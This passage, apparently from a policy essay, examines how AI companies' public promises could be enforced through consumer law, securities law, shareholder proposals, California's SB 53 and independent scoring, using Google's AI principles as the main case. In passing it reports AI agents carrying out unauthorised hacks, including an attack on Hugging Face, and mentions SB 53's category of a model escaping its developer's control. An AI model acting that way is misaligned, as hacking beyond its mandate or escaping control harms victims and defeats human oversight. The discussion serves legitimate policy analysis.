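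These are allegations, and OpenAI may have a good answer to them. But the disputed statements describe what OpenAI was doing at the time, so they can be checked against its own records, which might not be possible in a case about weapons. The attorney general can demand those records, which a journalist can't, but may not get them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

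### Misleading investors

Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

Many securities fraud claims over a company's ethics statements fail because courts treat the statements as puffery. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the company's standards of conduct, and shareholders sued because the company had promoted its high ethical standards. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it regarded the code of ethics as aspirational, not as a factual claim that everyone at the company obeyed it. Otherwise, almost any breach of a company's code could have become securities fraud, and companies might have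 stopped publishing codes. The drawback is that a company can use its code to reassure investors without being liable to them if it ignores the code.

In 2021 the same appeals court ruled against Alphabet over a more specific statement. Google had found a bug in 2018 that exposed private data on its Google+ social network, and did not disclose it for months, while Alphabet told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The court let a claim about those reports go ahead, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case.

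### The complaint about Israeli drone footage

In August 2025 a former Google employee tried to use securities law to hold the company to its AI principles, filing a confidential complaint with the SEC. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the complaint and the internal documents attached to it. In July 2024 someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division to help make Gemini more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, which it sometimes failed to analyse. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google staff made suggestions and ran tests, and after several messages the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself.

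Google's bans on weapons and some surveillance were still in force. The complaint alleges that Google broke both and misled investors by repeating them in its filings.

Google replied that it had only answered a general question, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The *Post* checked the price of Google's cloud video service, which tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that rate, $200 would pay for

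1,000 + 200 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2,333 minutes, or about 39 hours of video a month

This account may have paid a different rate because it used Gemini. But 39 hours of drone footage could still be meaningful, and the 2018 list had no exception for small customers.

Google has stronger defences than the size of the bill. It had promised not to "design or deploy" AI for the excluded uses, and answering a support request is arguably neither. The complaint connects the footage to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence. To prove fraud, the SEC would also need to show that someone responsible for the statements knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true. The support staff who saw the request didn't write Alphabet's filings, and the people who did had probably never heard of the request.

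The SEC declined to comment when the *Post* asked in February 2026, and there appears to have been no public sign of an investigation since. This doesn't mean it rejected the complaint. The SEC keeps complaints confidential, doesn't have to investigate them, and generally has five years to seek a fine. For now, the documents are better evidence that Google's help desk didn't apply the company's principles than that Alphabet defrauded anyone.

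### Shareholder proposals at Alphabet

Shareholders can put a proposal to a vote without having to prove anything. In June 2025 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal for an independent report. It would have examined how the company checks whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights abuses in conflict zones. Support was 4.50%, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*. If support falls below 5%, SEC rules allow a company to refuse for three years to hold another vote on much the same subject.

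In 2026, investors concerned about Google's military customers supported a proposal asking Alphabet to report on the risks of how it handles customers' and users' data. Two of the proposal's backers, writing in ImpactAlpha's *Google's business is now dependent on AI*, cite Google's work for the Pentagon, the US immigration authorities and Israel. They complain that the revised principles leave investors with "no objective metrics" for when Google will turn down a risky contract. The proposal won 6.01% of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

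Those figures understate the support among ordinary investors. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. They make up 6.9% of all shares but 58.9% of the votes, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes. If every Class B share was voted against the 2026 proposal, about 18.5% of the other votes were in favour. On the same assumption, the figure for the 2025 proposal is roughly 14%.

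So most outside investors also voted no, or followed the board's recommendation without much thought. But they couldn't have won anyway. About 12.37 billion votes were cast in 2026, of which at most 4.01 billion came from outside Class B. If every one of those had supported the proposal, it would have received

4.01 ÷ 12.37 ≈ 32%

A separate proposal to give every share one vote received 31.1% of the vote, close to this ceiling. It failed even though an estimated 96% of the outside votes supported it.

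Most American shareholder proposals are only advisory, so even a majority vote would not have forced Alphabet to turn down a military contract. Proposals can still get a response. Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, and later cited it when opposing a proposal on AI oversight. The board opposed another proposal, on AI-generated misinformation, by arguing that governance based on the company's AI Principles already reduced the risk. Alphabet can therefore cite its principles as a reason not to give investors a report, even though the principles are too vague for investors to enforce.

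Shareholder support for AI proposals is also falling. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) finds that average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024 and 7.6% in 2026. An investor who wants the weapons clause back would have a better chance by persuading Page and Brin, who together could probably get it restored.

### SB 53, which makes a company follow its own framework

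California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, goes further than deception law for one kind of company document. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

Such a developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google had no such duty when it removed the weapons clause from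 its principles.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties for companies that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false or misleading statement, fail to report a serious incident, or fail to follow their own frameworks. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

If a company's framework says it will test each model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release, and the company skips the test to meet a deadline, the attorney general could sue even if nobody was hurt or misled. This is much better than the other routes because the case depends on whether the company did what it wrote.

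However, the maximum penalty is only $1 million, which late amendments reduced from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was $402.8 billion, so it takes in $1 million about every 78 seconds. A company might fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine. It can also reduce its exposure by promising less, because it writes its own framework.

SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

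- given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Job losses and emissions, however large, don't fit this definition because they don't come from a single incident of these kinds. Selling a targeting system to an army doesn't normally fit either. An autonomous weapon that unlawfully killed more than 50 people might fit, but the law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which covers most of what the Pentagon would do with Gemini. The exclusion doesn't mention foreign governments, so unlawful killings on that scale by another country's autonomous weapon could in theory count.

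Accidents can fall outside parts of SB 53, California's AI safety law, even when they seem to be what it was written for. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. Most of the reportable categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have accepted Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

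The heading of the attorney general's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 appears to have led to no penalties so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois, but Congress could still override all three states' laws.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers can assess a promise that no court would enforce. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end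 of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Google third with 76.7% and Apple last with 13.3%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it describes are consistent only with 17%.)

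Small differences between companies' scores, such as Google meeting 23 indicators and OpenAI 25, mean little. The two people who scored each company at first agreed on only 76% of their judgements, and they would have agreed about half the time by guessing. The whole group discussed the disagreements before settling the scores, but the initial rate shows how much the vague wording of the commitments left open to interpretation.

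A company can also score zero either because it has no protection against theft or because it has excellent protection and keeps the details secret from thieves. A high score can be misleading too, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a good step even if the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its services makes abuse harder to detect. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did, since it may have been doing the same things already.

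The paper acknowledges most of this and argues that companies should have to disclose how they keep their commitments, which would make a score of zero much more informative. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company supplies AI to armed forces. One covers testing models for dangers that include chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and another covers whether a company supports training for students and workers.

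At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. The evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. That count, too, does not show whether the companies follow their frameworks.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro that month was a better test, because the Seoul signatories had also promised to be open about their models' abilities and risks. Google released the model to the public in late March and published its first safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its word. Google said it was keeping its public commitments. The politicians' complaint was reasonable, because a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. But the Seoul text set no deadline for reports, so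 it doesn't settle whether Google broke its word.

The Future of Life Institute, which also runs the pledge on autonomous weapons, publishes a broader AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts grades companies in six areas. These include risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks, but not sales to armies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and none of the other five companies got above a D. Expert graders can recognise an empty policy that would score well on a checklist. But they depend heavily on what companies publish or tell them, and their grades reflect their own views about which risks matter.

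Scores are still useful to people who want to put pressure on a company. Wang and colleagues cite research that found an older index of technology companies, Ranking Digital Rights, gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. A score might be even more useful if someone repeated it every year and recorded which promises had disappeared.

### One sentence from 2018 and one from 2025

Suppose leaked documents prove that Google engineers adapted a model for an allied army's system for choosing people to attack, once in March 2024 and again in March 2026. The first project conflicts with Google's 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI in weapons or in technology that mainly serves to injure people. For the second, the closest relevant commitment is the one Google made in 2025 to "implementing appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

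| Route | Could anyone prove a breach in 2024? | Could anyone prove a breach in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC or state attorney general | Probably, if the promise mattered to consumers | Only if Google did almost no review |
| Securities law | The statement was false, but knowledge and losses would be hard to prove | Very unlikely; a court would probably call it puffery |
| Shareholder proposal | No proof needed, but the founders could defeat it | The same |
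| SB 53 | No, it wasn't in force | No, because the sentence isn't part of a frontier AI framework |
| Public scoring | Yes, if the scorer accepts leaks | Hardly; Google might gain a point for describing its review |

Wang and colleagues wouldn't count the leak, because their scoring rules exclude leaked documents and press reports. They had a fair reason, since companies that attract more journalists would otherwise look worse. But the rule also means a company can't lose points for something it managed to hide.

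Another promise in Google's 2025 principles, that likely benefits will substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, might be slightly easier to enforce. A court would probably treat this as a statement of opinion, which can still be misleading if the company doesn't believe it. If an internal memo concluded that the 2026 project's risks exceeded its benefits, and Google went ahead while telling investors that it applied this test to every project, the investors would have some basis for a case, but without such a memo they probably wouldn't.

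The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid promises that outsiders can check. Google took on more legal risk by writing "we will not" than by writing "appropriate", and it could remove that risk for future projects by deleting the "we will not" sentence. No public evidence shows that this influenced the 2025 revision, though a lawyer advising Google at the time would have had good reason to raise it.
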